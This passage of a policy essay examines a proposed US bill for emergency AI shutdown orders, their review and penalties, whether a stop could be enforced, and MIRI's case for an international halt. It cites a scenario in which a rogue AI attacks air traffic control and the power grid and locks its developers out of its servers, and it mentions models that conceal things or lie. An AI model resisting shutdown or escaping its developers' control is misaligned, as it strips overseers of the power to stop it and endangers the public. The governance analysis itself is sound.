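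The bill's provisions on evidence are thin. The Secretary must "determine" that an incident has occurred, but the bill sets no standard of proof beyond what administrative law generally requires. Much of the information would come from the company, in a report it may file as late as 15 days after learning of the incident. The attack on Hugging Face was over within that time. The Secretary can demand documents and testimony and open an investigation, but must first know that there is something to investigate. California's idea of independent verifiers would give officials another source of information, provided the verifiers are good enough and the companies they inspect can't choose lenient ones.

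A company can seek review only after the stop takes effect. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. This sequence is right for a real emergency, because letting the company delay the order would defeat its purpose. But the order has no expiry date, and the Secretary has no duty to review it once the danger has passed. Congress could fix this by having every order lapse after, say, two weeks unless a judge extended it. The government could still issue an order within minutes, but it would have to show its evidence within days to keep it in force.

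Lieu answers fears of overreach by saying that the response is "graduated by design" and that the government would shut a model down only when nothing less would do. Under the bill, an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, but the Secretary needn't try a milder step first. The list of measures, from throttling to shutdown, appears among the things to consider when writing rules for companies. A court might read "proportionate" strictly, but it would be safer to write the sequence into the emergency power itself.

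The sponsors also compare the bill with ordinary consumer protection. Regulators already recall contaminated food, dangerous toys and defective cars. The comparison works for ordinary threats like these. But a recall happens only after somebody has found a defect that inspectors can demonstrate, so the comparison is less helpful in deciding what to do about a model that has only behaved suspiciously.

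Lieu cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring companies to keep a shutdown capability. That is strong agreement, but on the easier half of the bill. People who support the requirement may still disagree about whether a cabinet secretary should be able to order a shutdown.

The bill's list of supporters shows that people with different fears can back the same measure. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a lobby group, says that developers with good brakes will sell more. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, calls the bill "a great step" but says that the risk of extinction needs more work. Neither has to accept the other's reasons, but they might well disagree about the first order to stop a model if that model was profitable and had concealed something but hurt nobody.

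### If the company can't or won't obey

A shutdown order works only if someone can carry it out. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a scenario it treats as science fiction, in which a rogue AI disables air traffic control, attacks the electricity grid and changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its developers. Ordering the developers to shut it down would achieve nothing, because they would already be trying. The order would help only if the company had built a stop that the model couldn't reach. For the most extreme threats, the duty to maintain a working switch therefore matters more than the power to order its use.

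A company might also refuse to obey an emergency order. The bill allows penalties of up to $20 million a day for breaching its emergency section, which includes defying an order, and up to $2 million a day for breaking its general rules. If a company's model earns $100 million a day, the company could pay the maximum penalty and keep most of the money. The government could ask a court to enforce the order, which is stronger than a fine but slower.

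In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut power to a rogue AI. They think officials would most want to do so when a system is moderately dangerous and runs on hardware that people can identify. Even then, the hardware may be hard to locate, and data centres have on-site backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid. If a company won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues expect that the realistic option would be to go through the courts, with cutting grid power as a weak fallback. They criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

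National borders also limit what an emergency stop can do. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. The full quotation in the article's title refers to superintelligences "created in the US", which a British switch could not stop. But this argument applies only to extraordinary threats. A British regulator with the power to suspend a model's use in British hospitals or banks could prevent a good deal of ordinary harm wherever the model came from, and that power should not be refused just because it wouldn't stop a superintelligence.

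### Stopping everyone

A halt is a coordinated stop to developing or deploying frontier models in general, whether or not any particular system has misbehaved. Frazier and Klaassen cite polling in which six in ten American adults thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. They also point to legislation from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

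Researchers at MIRI described what a halt would require in two 2025 papers, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They want governments to build the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI internationally. They call this an "Off Switch", though it is much broader than an off-switch on one system. It would include knowing where advanced chips are, being able to monitor their use, and controlling who makes more. The halt itself would come later, when governments decided to use it.

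The case for a halt rests on extraordinary threats. Suppose a halt cost the world $1 trillion a year. It could never be worth that to prevent a yearly loss of $100 billion. At Apollo's valuation of $550 trillion for extinction, a halt would be worth the cost if it lowered the yearly probability of extinction by more than about 0.18 percentage points. MIRI's researchers think the danger is far greater than that. Someone who puts it at one in a million should oppose a halt, whatever they think of fraud or biased software.

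MIRI believes there might be no second chance after the first uncontrollable system, so it wants governments to act on a model's capability rather than wait for ten deaths or for a model to be caught lying. Training compute is the usual proxy for capability because officials can count chips more easily than they can measure intelligence. The proxy is imperfect, since developers also improve models after the initial training.

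The MIRI papers claim that the capacity would be useful against loss of control and also against misuse by malicious people, war between great powers, and the concentration of power or permanent authoritarian rule. Governments that disagree about superintelligence could therefore build the capacity together and argue later about when to use it. But most of these other dangers are also catastrophes, so the papers offer less to someone worried about wrong medical advice or a deleted database.

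One problem Colgan and colleagues identify is finding the machines on which a dangerous agent is running. A reliable register of large computing clusters would help officials do this, both in a limited incident like the one in July and with a superintelligence, if the agent was using registered hardware. The register would also let a government see a great deal of what companies and researchers were doing, so Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about powers that keep growing applies fully to it.

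A halt also needs a rule for when it ends. A company whose model has a fault can fix the fault and ask to restart. But to end a halt on building more capable systems, somebody would have to show that people could build them safely, and researchers might not be able to show this without building some of them.
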